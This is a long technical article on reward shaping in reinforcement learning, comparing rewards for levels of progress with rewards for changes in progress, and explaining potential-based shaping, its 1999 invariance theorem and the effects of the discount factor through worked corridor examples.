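# Rewarding changes in progress instead of levels of progress in reinforcement learning

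## Paying an agent for change rather than for position

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called the agent learns a task by trial and error from numerical rewards. A designer writes the rule that sets these rewards. Many tasks have a natural measure of progress, such as the distance to a goal, the points in a game, or the share of a job completed. The rule can reward the agent at every moment for how far along it is, or for how much further along it is than a moment ago. Designers often choose the second. The two rules differ by only a couple of lines of code, but an agent that does well under one can do badly under the other.

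### States, actions and rewards

The agent acts in an environment, which may be a simulated robot, a game or a folder of files on a computer. At each step it receives the state, which is a description of the current situation, and chooses an action using a rule called the policy. The environment then returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number. Learning means adjusting the policy to increase the total reward. Many tasks are divided into episodes. An episode ends when the agent reaches a terminal state, such as a goal or a crash, or when it reaches a step limit.

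The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of an episode's rewards, each multiplied by the discount factor once for every step of delay. The discount factor, γ, is between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and for 0.84 if it needs 17. Only the next reward matters when γ = 0, while at γ = 1 the return is a plain sum, unaffected by delay. In a small one-dimensional grid with a reward of 1 at the goal, Murphy finds that at γ = 1 every action in every cell has a value of exactly 1, because the agent can always turn round and reach the goal later. At γ = 0.9, the shortest path has the highest value.

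### When success is rare

A reward given only for success is the easiest to write, but it is hard to learn from. Suppose a corridor has ten cells, numbered 0 to 9, with the agent starting in cell 0 and the goal in cell 9. Each episode ends at the goal or after 50 steps. An untrained agent that steps left or right with equal probability, and stays put when it bumps into the end wall, would need 90 steps on average to reach the goal, so about two in three episodes end with no reward. With a hundred cells, the average is 9,900 steps.

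Language models that work through long computer tasks face the same difficulty. *Tev* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) quantifies it for a common training method that runs a group of attempts at one task and reinforces those that scored above the group's average. If every attempt fails, none is above average and the model learns nothing from the group. With eight attempts per group, this happens in 66% of groups for a model that solves the task 5% of the time, and in 92% for one that solves it 1% of the time. A group with a single success helps little more, because the seven failures all receive the same negative mark, however close they came.

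Designers therefore add a second, denser signal, the shaping reward, to speed up learning. It supplements the task reward, which represents what the designer wants done. A plausible shaping reward can go badly wrong. Murphy gives the example of a soccer agent that is rewarded for touching the ball and may learn to touch it over and over instead of playing the game.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of slides on the 1999 paper of the same name by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, gives a version with numbers. An agent on a bicycle receives a reward of −1 for every step and 100 at the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so each round trip gives a net reward of 1. The example has no discounting or time limit, so enough round trips give more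 than any reward at the goal. Klassen also quotes a real case from 1998, in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a learning agent for driving a bicycle towards a goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

The fix is to subtract 3 for every step back. A round trip then earns a total reward of −2, as it did without the bonus. The bonus for each step is now the difference between two numbers, one for the place the bicycle left and one for the place it reached.

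### The corridor under two rewards

Such a number is usually called a potential, written Φ, and it measures how far along the agent is in each state. In the corridor the natural choice is the cell number, from 0 at the start to 9 at the goal. (A University of Queensland textbook defines closeness on a grid as 1 − (distance to the goal / largest possible distance), which here is the cell number divided by nine.) A level reward gives the agent Φ itself at every step. A progress difference gives it Φ(new state) − Φ(old state), which in the corridor is +1 for a step towards the goal, −1 for a step away and 0 for standing still.

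Three agents show how far apart the two rewards are. The first walks straight to the goal. The second walks to cell 8, one short of the goal, and stands there until the time limit. The third walks to cell 4 and then paces between cells 5 and 4 until time runs out. With γ = 1 and no other reward, the totals are these:

| Behaviour | Steps | Level reward | Progress difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks straight to the goal | 9 | 45 | 9 |
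| Waits in cell 8 | 50 | 372 | 8 |
| Paces between cells 4 and 5 | 50 | 217 | 4 |

Under the level reward, the walker collects 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45 by the time it reaches the goal. The agent in cell 8 collects 36 on the way there and 8 more for each of the 42 remaining steps. Even the pacing agent, which never comes near the goal, earns almost five times as much as the walker. The walker earns the least of the three because reaching the goal ends the episode, so it collects no further reward.

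A bonus for reaching the goal could make finishing more rewarding than waiting, but it would have to exceed 327, the difference between 372 and 45. This threshold rises with the time limit, to 727 if the agent has 100 steps instead of 50.

When the reward is the change in progress, the walker scores highest. The agent in cell 8 earned its 8 points on the way there and gets nothing for the 42 steps it stands still, so the length of the episode no longer affects its total. The pacing agent gains 1 point and loses it again 23 times. However, an agent that paces for 40 steps and then walks to the goal also totals 9, because the undiscounted difference neither rewards nor penalizes delay. A designer who wants speed has to add a discount factor or a small penalty per step.

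The trouble with the level reward comes partly from where its zero lies. In an undated PyTorch forum thread, *Very simple environment with continuous action space fails to learn effectively*, a user describes an agent that receives the negative of its distance to a target at every step. Applied to the corridor, that rule gives the walker −36, the waiting agent −78 and the pacing agent −233, which is the right order because every extra step now lowers the total. But an agent can also do better by ending the episode early without reaching the goal. If there is a pit one cell behind the start and a fall ends the episode, an agent that jumps in at once gets −10, compared with −36 for walking to the goal. The person who replied in the thread recommends rewarding the decrease in distance instead, though for a different reason, that large penalties far from the target might disrupt training. Adding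 a constant to Φ in every cell changes all the level totals but none of the difference totals, so the choice of zero does not matter when the reward is the difference.

Waiting next to the goal is still a concern in robotics research. In *Fiatlux*, Bushuyeu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark in which a simulated humanoid has to put a ladder under a light fixture, climb it and change the bulb, in an episode of up to 72,000 steps. Their progress terms reward approaching, penalize retreating and give nothing for holding position. They give each completion bonus only once, on the first step at which its condition holds. They point out that a seated bulb stays seated, so a bonus on every step would reward the robot for waiting until the episode ends with the bulb in place. They base this on arithmetic and report no agent that learned to do it, but the problem is the same as in the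 corridor example, with its 372 against 45, on a larger scale.

### Store, subtract, store again

A program needs one extra variable to pay for change. For the corridor the whole mechanism is:

```
at the start of an episode:
    previous = potential(state)

at every step:
    current  = potential(state)
    reward   = current - previous
    previous = current
```

A level reward would need only the line `reward = current`. The first assignment ensures that the first reward compares two states of the same episode.

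The pattern is easy to recognise in working code. OmniGibson, a Stanford simulator for household robots, uses it in *potential_reward*, which computes and stores the potential after each reset. At each step it subtracts the new potential from the stored one, multiplies the difference by a weight to get the reward, and overwrites the stored value. The subtraction is the reverse of the one in the corridor example because the potential here is usually the distance to a goal, so smaller is better. Sign conventions and variable names vary between projects. In Oleg Klimov's *lunar_lander.py*, the code for a popular moon-landing exercise, the stored value is named `prev_shaping`.

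None of these lines contains a discount factor, but the exact form that Ng, Harada and Russell analysed does. Their potential-based shaping adds γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state) to the task reward, and they proved that this leaves the best policies unchanged.

### A hint, or the whole task

The same code can serve two purposes. In the first, the difference is a hint that accompanies a separate task reward. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) train agents to cross small grids with walls or lava in the way. The task reward, which alone defines success, is 1 − 0.9 × (steps/324) on reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. They add a shaping reward based on the distance to the goal. The program computes this distance from the full map, and only during training, while the agent sees only a small patch of the grid around itself. The hint can therefore use information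 that the agent won't have after training. However, according to the University of Queensland textbook, potential-based shaping may lengthen learning as well as shorten it.

Code often combines the two kinds of reward into one number. MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Lunar-Lander*, a variant of the moon-landing exercise, instead returns four separate values: 100 points gained for landing or lost for crashing, the shaping reward, a fuel penalty for the main engine, and another for the side engines.

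The reward for progress can be smaller or larger than the reward for completion. Hu and colleagues give a reward of 1 for a solved task and add a quarter of the total change in a completion score that runs from 0 to 1, so a failed attempt can earn at most 0.25. In the light-bulb benchmark of Bushuyeu and colleagues, a perfect run scores 55 points, of which 30 come from progress and 25 from completing things. At that weight, it is hard to argue that the progress terms are there only to speed up learning, since they also determine how much a half-finished job is worth.

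In the second use, progress is itself the goal rather than a hint toward a separate one. In Gymnasium's *Ant*, a standard exercise, a simulated four-legged robot has to move forward, with no finish line. A version of Ant for Nvidia's Isaac Gym simulator, which the robotics library Rofunc reproduces, sets a target 1,000 units ahead of the robot, mainly to give it a direction, and tracks its approach with two variables, `potentials` and `prev_potentials`. Rewarding the robot for its position at every step would be a poor way to encourage running, because a robot that sprinted a short way and then stood still would keep receiving reward for the rest of the episode.

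When the reward for change is a hint added to the task reward, the designer can test it by comparing the best policies with and without it. A good hint leaves them the same. When the reward for change is the whole task reward, there is nothing left to compare with if it is removed, so the designer must instead check that the rewards add up to the quantity they care about. Rewards for forward motion pass this test because, without a discount factor, they add up to the net distance covered, and running back and forth adds nothing.

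Outside a ten-cell corridor, the discount factor, the way episodes end and the choice of potential determine whether the sum behaves as intended. Some common changes to the reward, such as clipping large differences, ignoring lost progress or rewarding only a new best, break the cancellation that kept the pacing agent's total at 4.

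## Why the differences add up to start and finish only

The pacing agent's gains and losses cancelled, and the same happens on any route, however irregular. Call the states of an episode s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, the state after the last of T steps. With γ = 1, the progress differences add up to:

```
(Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + (Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T−1))  =  Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)
```

The sum adds a state's potential when the agent arrives and subtracts it when the agent leaves, so every potential between start and finish cancels out. Mathematicians call this telescoping. For example, an agent that visits cells 0, 1, 2, 1, 2 and 3 earns +1, +1, −1, +1 and +1. The total is 3, the number of the last cell minus the number of the first.

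### The same sum with discounting

When γ is below 1, the plain difference no longer cancels, because a later loss weighs less than an earlier gain. The exact form, γΦ(new state) − Φ(old state), restores the cancellation. The reward at step t counts γᵗ times in the return, so its contribution is:

```
γᵗ × (γΦ(s_t+1) − Φ(s_t))  =  γᵗ⁺¹Φ(s_t+1) − γᵗΦ(s_t)
```

Each term on the right is now a potential multiplied by γ once for every step so far. The right-hand side is again a plain difference, so its sum over the episode telescopes to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares this with physics, where the energy needed to move against a force such as gravity depends only on where the path starts and ends.

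*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) explains the cancellation as a reward that the next step takes back. With γ = 0.9, an agent that arrives in cell 5 gains 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and then loses 5 on its next step. Discounted by one step, that loss is also worth 4.5, so the two cancel.

Suppose the agent goes from cell 4 to cell 5 and back. The first step gives 0.9 × 5 − 4 = 0.5, and the second gives 0.9 × 4 − 5 = −1.4, or −1.26 after discounting. The total is −0.76. An agent that stays in cell 4 for two steps gets −0.4 each time, which also totals −0.76 after discounting. Any two routes with the same start, finish and number of steps earn the same discounted total.

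The agent cannot change −Φ(s₀). The other term, γᵀΦ(s_T), goes to zero in a task that never ends if Φ is bounded. In a task that does end, the designer removes it by setting Φ to zero at terminal states. In either case, every policy receives the same total shaping reward, −Φ(s₀).

### The theorem of 1999

Ng, Harada and Russell worked with Markov decision processes, tasks where the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Their theorem holds for any potential Φ that is a function of the state. If the exact form is added to the task reward, the same policies are optimal with or without it.

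The shaping reward must use the same γ as the return. Klassen lists two further conditions for γ = 1. The task must have an end state that the agent cannot leave and where it earns no more reward, and every policy must eventually reach that state. A corridor without a step limit breaks the second condition, because an agent that stands still never reaches the goal.

The invariance is older than the 1999 paper. *Reward Shaping*, an undated chapter of course notes, traces it to work by Porteus in 1975 and credits Ng, Harada and Russell with proving it again and adding a partial converse.

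The proof uses action values. The optimal action value Q*(s, a) is the expected return of an agent that takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. If R is the task reward and s′ the next state, these values satisfy the Bellman equation:

```
Q*(s, a)  =  expected value of [ R + γ max Q*(s′, a′) ]
```

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. Klassen subtracts Φ(s) from both sides, then adds γΦ(s′) to the reward and subtracts it again inside the maximum:

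```
Q*(s, a) − Φ(s)  =  expected value of [ R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ]
```

The reward in the second equation is the task reward plus the shaping reward, and Q* − Φ replaces Q* on both sides. This is the Bellman equation of the shaped task, so the optimal action values of the shaped task are Q*(s, a) − Φ(s).

The shift depends on the state, not the action, so the values of all actions in a state drop by the same amount and the best action stays the best. In the corridor with γ = 0.9 and a task reward of 1 at the goal, stepping right from cell 4 has a value of 0.656 and stepping left has a value of 0.531. Shaping with the cell number (and zero at the goal) lowers both values by 4, to −3.344 and −3.469, so the gap stays at 0.125.

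Klassen adds that the same shift applies to the values of any fixed policy, so near-optimal policies remain near-optimal. The ranking of all policies also stays the same. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) stresses that this holds whether or not the potential is correct. If a designer numbered the corridor backwards, the best policy would still be to walk to the goal, although the agent might take longer to learn it.

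Φ must be bounded, which is easy to overlook when there are infinitely many states. Jenner and colleagues describe a number line on which the agent can only move away from zero, to the left or to the right. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent gets a bonus of 1 for every step to the right and nothing for steps to the left. This bonus has the exact potential form, with a potential of 0 at the origin and everywhere to the left, and 1.11, 2.35, 3.72 and so on to the right. But going right forever earns a total discounted bonus of 10 and going left earns 0, so the bonus changes the best policy. This happens because the potential grows as fast as discounting shrinks it, so the last term of the sum never disappears.

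The proof also fails if Φ depends on the action. The shift then differs between actions, so the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back before comparing them. In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) found an error of this kind in a method by Harutyunyan and colleagues that learns a potential from advice during training. Harutyunyan and colleagues had claimed that no correction was needed if the learned potential started at zero. Behboudian and colleagues, with Harutyunyan as a co-author, showed that the agent could settle on a worse policy, which the original experiments had not tested for. The corrected method preserved the optimal policy but no longer made learning faster, even with good advice.

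### Why no other form is always safe

The 1999 paper also proves the converse, which *Robusta* (2021), a paper on feature selection, restates in full. If a shaping reward does not have the exact form for any Φ, then for some transition probabilities and some task reward, no optimal policy of the shaped task is optimal in the original.

A bonus is guaranteed to preserve the best policy only if it comes from some potential. Suppose the corridor has no step limit, γ is 0.9 and the goal gives 1. The designer adds 0.2 for every step to the right and subtracts nothing for steps to the left, a bonus that no potential produces. In cell 8, the agent can finish at once for 1.2 or pace between cells 7 and 8 forever for about 0.95, so the best policy still finishes. If the designer lowers the goal reward to 0.5, finishing is worth 0.7 and pacing is still worth about 0.95, so the best policy never enters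 the goal. If the bonus had exactly matched a potential, the designer would not have had to check either case.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) cautions that the result does not require every useful shaping reward to be potential-based. It means only that no other form is safe in every possible environment.

The 1999 proof assumes that designers know nothing about their environment, so it allows for an action that carries the agent from any state to any other. Designers usually know something, such as that an agent in a grid cannot teleport. Jenner and colleagues prove that this knowledge alone does not make other added rewards safe, provided that whenever two different moves out of a state are possible, different actions could produce them. Under that condition, bounded potentials still give the only additions that are safe for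 every task reward and every environment that fits what the designer knows.

The designer has more freedom if the reward can depend on the history of the episode. Bahrpeyma describes a method by Forbes and colleagues that gives the agent a bonus of any form, such as one for visiting unfamiliar places, and takes it back with interest before the episode ends. This works like the earlier loan, but with a longer term. At γ = 0.9, the method subtracts 1.23 to take back a bonus of 1 two steps later.

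### Testing a reward with closed loops

The theorem requires a suitable Φ to exist, which can be hard to tell from a reward function with half a dozen terms. In the lecture slides *Shaping*, Parr (2024) starts from the condition that, without discounting, the shaping rewards around every closed loop must add up to zero. This condition does not involve Φ.

Rewards that are potential differences add up to zero around any loop, because a loop starts and finishes in the same state. Conversely, if rewards add up to zero around every loop, they are differences in some potential Φ. We can set Φ to 0 at a base state and define Φ of any other state as the total reward on some route from the base. If two routes to the same state had different totals, the agent could go out by either one and take the same path back in both cases, and at least one of these two loops would not add up to zero. So all routes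 to a state have the same total, and the reward for each step is Φ of the state it reaches minus Φ of the state it leaves.

This argument works only if the agent can get back from every state. If a robot drops an egg, no sequence of actions restores it, so there may be no loop to test. The designer then has to compare two different routes between the same two states.

Suppose the agent in the corridor can also jump two cells at once. It jumps from cell 4 to cell 6, then walks back in single steps. The progress differences are +2, −1 and −1, which add up to zero. Now suppose the designer squares each difference but keeps its sign, to encourage larger moves. The same loop then gives +4, −1 and −1, a net reward of 2 each time the agent repeats it. This reward still penalizes retreat, and any single move followed by its exact reverse still adds up to zero. The fault appears only when the agent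 advances and retreats in steps of different sizes.

To test working code, a designer can switch off the task reward, drive the agent around a loop and add up the remaining reward without discounting. The agent has to return to exactly the same state, so a robot that comes back to its starting point at a different speed has not completed the loop. A nonzero total proves that the reward is not a potential difference, but a zero total on one loop proves little, so it makes sense to try others with different speeds, directions and actions.

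In some environments, the designer needs to check only a short list of loops. On an open grid with single-cell moves, the list is standing still, each step followed by its reverse, and each square of four cells, because longer loops are combinations of these. If there is a wall in the middle, the designer also needs to check a loop around it.

With discounting, even the exact form gives a nonzero total around most loops, as with the −0.76 for pacing. Jenner and colleagues therefore compare pairs of two-step routes with the same start and finish. If any two moves out of the same state can lead to a common state one step later, and the two routes in every such pair have equal totals, then the reward comes from a bounded potential.

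### A loop can pay at every step

Bahrpeyma points out that individual steps in a loop can have positive shaping rewards, so it is too strong to say, as some descriptions of the theorem do, that a loop earns no shaping reward. Every step in a loop can even have a positive reward.

In the corridor with a hundred cells, suppose Φ is the negative of the distance to the goal and γ = 0.9. An agent 20 cells from the goal steps back to a distance of 21 and receives 0.9 × (−21) + 20 = 1.1. It then steps forward again and receives 0.9 × (−20) + 21 = 3, so it has received a positive reward on both steps without getting any closer to the goal.

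The pacing still brings no advantage. From a distance of 20, the discounted shaping rewards add up to 20 whatever the agent does. The loop gives 1.1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.8, but it also delays all later rewards by two steps, which reduces the remaining 20 to 16.2, so the total is again 20.

A step in the right direction can also produce a negative shaping reward. If Φ is the cell number, a step from cell 20 to cell 21 gives 0.9 × 21 − 20 = −1.1. Müller and Kudenko show that, for any positive potential, the shaping reward is negative when the potential rises by less than Φ × (1 − γ)/γ. At γ = 0.9 that is a ninth of the current potential. Rewards with the wrong sign don't change the optimal policy, but they can slow learning because an untrained agent reacts to individual rewards.

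### Shaping as a choice of starting values

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, shows what shaping does during training. It keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each state. After every step, it moves its estimate for the action it just took part of the way towards the reward plus γ times the highest estimate in the new state.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011; first appeared in 2003) compares two such learners. One receives the exact shaping reward, while the other receives only the task reward but starts with each entry in its table higher by Φ(s). Wiewiora proves that both make identical corrections if they have the same experiences.

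For example, both learners compute the same error on their first step from cell 4 to cell 5, with γ = 0.9 and no task reward. The shaped learner's table starts at zero and it receives a shaping reward of 0.5, so its error is 0.5. The unshaped learner receives no reward, but its table starts with 4 and 5 for the two cells, so its error is 0.9 × 5 − 4 = 0.5. The errors match because the potential enters each calculation once, through either the reward or the table.

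The two tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. The learners therefore behave identically if they choose actions by comparing values within a state. This covers agents that always take the highest-valued action, agents that sometimes pick at random instead, and agents that use the common softmax rule, which makes higher-valued actions more likely. Wiewiora extends the result to Sarsa and other methods that learn from successive estimates, and suggests that a designer who uses a table can set its initial values to Φ instead of adding the shaping reward.

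The potential can be seen as a first guess at the value of each state, which experience gradually corrects. The best guess would be the optimal value. With that potential, according to Klassen, every state in the shaped task has an optimal value of zero, which makes the task easy to learn. For a grid where moves succeed only 80% of the time and each step gives a reward of −1, the 1999 paper divided the distance to the goal by 0.8 to estimate the number of steps still needed, then used the negative of that number as the potential.

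But Müller and Kudenko found that even a perfect potential can fail if the value table is initialized badly. They trained agents on a 25-by-25 grid with the true optimal values as Φ. When every table entry started at 1 or at −1, learning did not converge within 100,000 steps. When the entries started at 0, it converged quickly but took a long time to become stable, and starting 0.01 lower solved that problem. With this potential, the best action gives a combined reward of exactly 0 and every other action gives less. An agent that starts at 1 has to try every action before it can tell which is best. One that starts at −1 may keep repeating a mediocre action because it turns out better than −1.

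Wiewiora left open whether the equivalence holds for continuous states. Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming that it holds for neural networks, for arbitrary learning rules, or for agents whose choices depend on the absolute size of the values. Most modern agents use neural networks, so for them the equivalence is a way to think about shaping rather than a replacement for it. The equivalence also fails when Φ changes during training, although policy invariance survives if each step subtracts the old state's potential as it was when the agent left that state and adds the new state's potential as it was when the agent arrived.

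### An exact potential cannot define a task

If the task reward is zero everywhere, all policies are equally good. Adding an exact potential term preserves that ranking, so they remain equally good. Müller and Kudenko likewise note that in tasks with a goal, the incentive to finish in the goal has to come from the original reward, because potential-based shaping cannot create it.

In the corridor, with γ = 1 and Φ set to zero at the goal, the walker earns 1 for each of its first eight steps and loses 8 on the last one, for a total of zero. Without that final loss, the three agents' totals of 9, 8 and 4 were the numbers of the cells where they ended up. The reward ranked them correctly because it left the final potential in the sum.

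When a change in progress is the only reward, everything the agent learns about the task comes from how that reward departs from exact potential-based shaping. The potential may not be zero at the end of an episode, the code may omit the discount factor (Parr notes that this sometimes happens in practice), or gains and losses may count at different rates. A designer who switched to exact potential-based shaping to make the reward safer would remove these errors, but also the agent's only information about the task.

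## What happens when the discount factor is left out

The store-and-subtract code for the corridor leaves out the discount factor, although the learner applies it. New code often has the same mismatch. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had language models write reward functions for grid worlds and simulated robots. Their method does not ensure that these functions include the discount factor, so the researchers do not claim policy invariance for them.

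### A small level reward remains

Adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) splits the plain difference into two parts:

```
Φ(s′) − Φ(s)  =  [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)]  +  (1 − γ)Φ(s′)
```

The part in brackets is exact shaping, and the rest is a level reward multiplied by 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99, a step from cell 4 to cell 5 of the corridor gives a reward of 1, of which 0.95 is exact shaping and 0.05 is the new cell's number, 5, multiplied by 0.01.

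Without γ in the shaping reward, the agent receives the full Φ(s′) on arriving in s′ and loses Φ(s′) one step later. Discounting reduces that loss to γΦ(s′), so the two no longer cancel and the agent keeps (1 − γ)Φ(s′).

The same bookkeeping gives the total for an episode of T steps. The potential of the state at step t counts γᵗ⁻¹ when the agent arrives and −γᵗ when it leaves, which leaves (1 − γ)γᵗ⁻¹. The agent never arrives in its starting state and never leaves its last one, so the discounted total is:

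```
γ^(T−1) Φ(s_T)  +  (1 − γ) × [Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + … + γ^(T−2) Φ(s_T−1)]  −  Φ(s₀)
```

*Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives the same total for robots that learn from progress scores, which a trained model estimates from camera images.

The weights on Φ(s₁) to Φ(s_T) add up to 1. The powers of γ in the brackets sum to (1 − γᵀ⁻¹)/(1 − γ), so the states before the last have a combined weight of 1 − γᵀ⁻¹, and the last state has a weight of γᵀ⁻¹. The total is therefore a weighted average of the potentials the agent reaches, minus the potential where it started. An average cannot exceed its largest entry, so no behaviour can earn more than the highest potential minus Φ(s₀), however long the episode lasts.

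### Getting there early and staying there

Suppose a task never ends, γ is 0.99, and the agent can move between a low state with Φ = 0, where it starts, and a high state with Φ = 1. The discounted totals are:

| Behaviour | Level reward | Plain difference | Exact shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbs at once and stays | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| Climbs and descends for ever | 50.3 | 0.503 | 0 |
| Waits 100 steps, climbs and stays | 36.6 | 0.366 | 0 |
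| Never climbs | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the plain difference in potential as the reward, the agent does best to reach high potential early and stay there. The alternating agent earns 1 − 0.99 + 0.99² − …, which is 1/1.99, or about half of what it would earn by staying at the top. Each round trip from the bottom adds 0.01 because the loss comes one step after the gain and is discounted more, so a loop is slightly better than staying at the bottom.

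The plain difference gives exactly a hundredth of the level reward in every row. In a task that never ends, policies always rank in the same order under both rewards, because the discounted total of the plain difference equals that of the level reward times 1 − γ, minus a constant for the starting state. The leftover is small on each step, but in such a task it causes all of the difference in return between policies, since exact shaping contributes the same −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does.

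The two rewards differ when an episode ends. Under the level reward, an agent that reaches the goal collects nothing further. Under the plain difference, the last state has a weight of γᵀ⁻¹ in the total, the same weight it would have if the agent stayed there forever. The agent therefore loses nothing by finishing early, as long as the code uses the goal's actual potential on the last step. At γ = 0.99, the three corridor agents earn 8.65 for walking to the goal, 7.73 for waiting in cell 8 and 4.12 for pacing, the same order as without discounting.

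Tan and colleagues consider the leftover more dangerous. They argue that it rewards stagnation, because a robot may prefer staying in a safe state with high progress to making a risky attempt at finishing. This argument holds only if finishing is risky, because a finished task has the highest progress and a robot that could finish safely would do so.

Suppose a robot has reached 0.9 progress out of 1, and a failed attempt at the last step would leave it at 0 for good. If progress is its only reward, it should try only if its chance of success is above 90%. Adding a reward of 1 for completing the task lowers this threshold to 45%. With exact shaping and the same completion reward, it should try if it has any chance of success. Setting γ = 1 would not remove the robot's caution, because the sum of plain differences would still include the final level.

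Tan and colleagues report that average success on three real-robot tasks fell from 85.0% to 41.3% without policy-invariant shaping, and that the robots stalled once they reached states that were good enough. This fits their argument, but their results table describes the weaker variant only as lacking policy-invariant shaping, so it does not show how much of the fall came from the missing γ.

### Exact shaping can reward standing still

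Restoring γ can reward an agent for standing still, which can look like a bug. If Φ is the negative of the distance to the goal, an agent that stays where it is receives γ × (−distance) + distance, or (1 − γ) × distance, on every step. This reward is larger the further the agent is from the goal.

In the corridor with γ = 0.99, an agent that never leaves the start gets 0.09 per step. Without discounting, the walker gets a total of 9.36, which the idle agent exceeds after 105 steps. With discounting, the walker gets exactly 9, and the idle agent's total only approaches 9 if it stays at the start forever. The exact form gives neither agent an advantage, so the task reward determines which does better.

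The learner maximises the discounted sum of rewards, but training software often plots the undiscounted sum. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid experiments, γ is 0.99 and Φ is the negative of the remaining distance divided by the starting distance. An agent that spends all 324 steps at its starting distance collects 3.24 in undiscounted shaping rewards. In a successful 20-step episode, the same per-step term adds only about 0.1.

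This reversal appeared in three runs that never learned the task. Episodes that ran out of time had undiscounted totals of 2.51 to 2.77, while the rare episodes that reached the goal had 2.11 to 2.14. With discounting, standing at the starting distance until the time limit gives about 0.96, and reaching the goal in 20 steps gives about 1.78, including the task reward. The true objective therefore favours the goal by a wide margin, but someone looking only at the undiscounted totals could easily conclude that the reward favours getting stuck. Plotting the task reward on its own avoids this confusion.

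The per-step term may still affect learning, because the algorithm works with individual rewards and short sums, and the training code rescales rewards based on their observed size. But it alone does not explain these failures, because some runs also failed after Khabibullaev and Dandekar shifted the potential so that standing still was penalized instead of rewarded.

### The sign and offset of the potential

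Suppose a robot moves at 1 metre per second and chooses an action 50 times per second, so each step covers 0.02 metres. The designer could set Φ to the distance from a point behind the robot, which is positive, or to the negative of the distance to a target ahead. If both distances are 10 metres and γ is 0.99, the rewards for the next step are:

| Next step | Plain difference | Exact, Φ = 10 | Exact, Φ = −10 |
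|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0.02 | −0.080 | 0.120 |
| Standing still | 0 | −0.100 | 0.100 |
| Backward | −0.02 | −0.120 | 0.080 |

The three moves are in the correct order in every column, but only the plain difference has the right sign in every row. Exact shaping penalizes steady forward motion when the potential is positive and rewards retreat when it is negative.

If the potential Φ is the negative of the distance to the goal, moving away still produces a positive reward when the increase in distance is less than the current distance times (1 − γ)/γ. The same factor applies to small gains when Φ is positive. At γ = 0.99, the factor is 1/99, so a robot 10 metres from its target can back away by up to 10 centimetres per step and still receive a positive reward. The threshold grows with the size of the potential, so the reward is most likely to have the wrong sign near the goal if Φ is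 positive and grows towards it, and far from the goal if Φ is the negative of the distance.

The reward's sign matters most early in training. Müller and Kudenko show that the first update in Q-learning raises the estimate for an action only if the reward exceeds (1 − γ) times the initial estimate. If all estimates start at zero, a positive reward makes an action more attractive than untried ones even if it led away from the goal, and a negative reward makes an action less attractive even if it made progress.

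A designer can correct this by adding a constant c to Φ in every non-terminal state, which changes the exact shaping reward by −(1 − γ)c on every step that doesn't end the episode. To add an amount b to each of these steps, Müller and Kudenko set c to b/(γ − 1). They choose b to offset both the initial estimates and any constant reward per step. If the estimates start at zero and the task gives a reward of −1 per step, b is 1, and at γ = 0.99, c is −100.

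This adds 100 to the reward for the step into any terminal state, whether the agent reached the goal or crashed, because Φ stays at zero there. Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculate that the discounted total of every episode that reaches a terminal state changes by the same amount, so the shift does not favour crashing overall. But an untrained agent may still be drawn to the first terminal state it finds.

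The plain difference doesn't depend on this choice on ordinary steps, because a constant c cancels in the subtraction. In the identity, the constant adds (1 − γ)c to the leftover and subtracts the same amount from the exact part.

### When to put γ back

Leaving out the discount factor changes nothing when γ = 1. When γ is below 1, the omission is harmless if the designer wants the agent to reach high potential early and stay there. This is the case when the whole task is to move forward, or when the goal has the highest potential and the agent can reach it without much risk or a long detour.

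When the plain difference is added to a task reward as a hint, the bound on its total gives a quick check of whether it could change the best policy. For two policies with the same starting state, the discounted totals of the plain difference can differ by at most the range of Φ (its highest value minus its lowest). Suppose Φ runs from 0 to 1 and the goal gives a reward of 10. At γ = 0.99, reaching the goal after 100 steps is worth 3.66, which is more than the maximum difference of 1 from the hint. After about 230 steps, the goal is worth less than 1, and the bound no longer rules out a change in the best policy.

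The designer should put γ back if the path to the goal passes through states with low potential. Suppose an agent is in a dead end with Φ = 0.8. To reach the goal, where Φ is 1 and the task reward is 1, it must first spend 150 steps at Φ = 0.2. With γ = 0.99 and the plain difference, staying earns 0 and leaving earns −0.20, so the best policy is to stay. With exact shaping, leaving is better by 0.22, the discounted value of the task reward. A potential that accounted for the walls would also help, but exact shaping makes leaving the better choice even with the flawed potential.

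### Using the same γ in the reward and the learner

Exact shaping must use the learner's γ, but this rule is easy to break because the environment and the learner are usually separate programs. If the reward uses a factor g and the learner uses γ, the reward on each step differs from exact shaping by (g − γ)Φ(s′). In a task that never ends, the discounted total of the shaping reward is (g − γ)/(1 − γ) times the weighted average of the levels, minus Φ(s₀).

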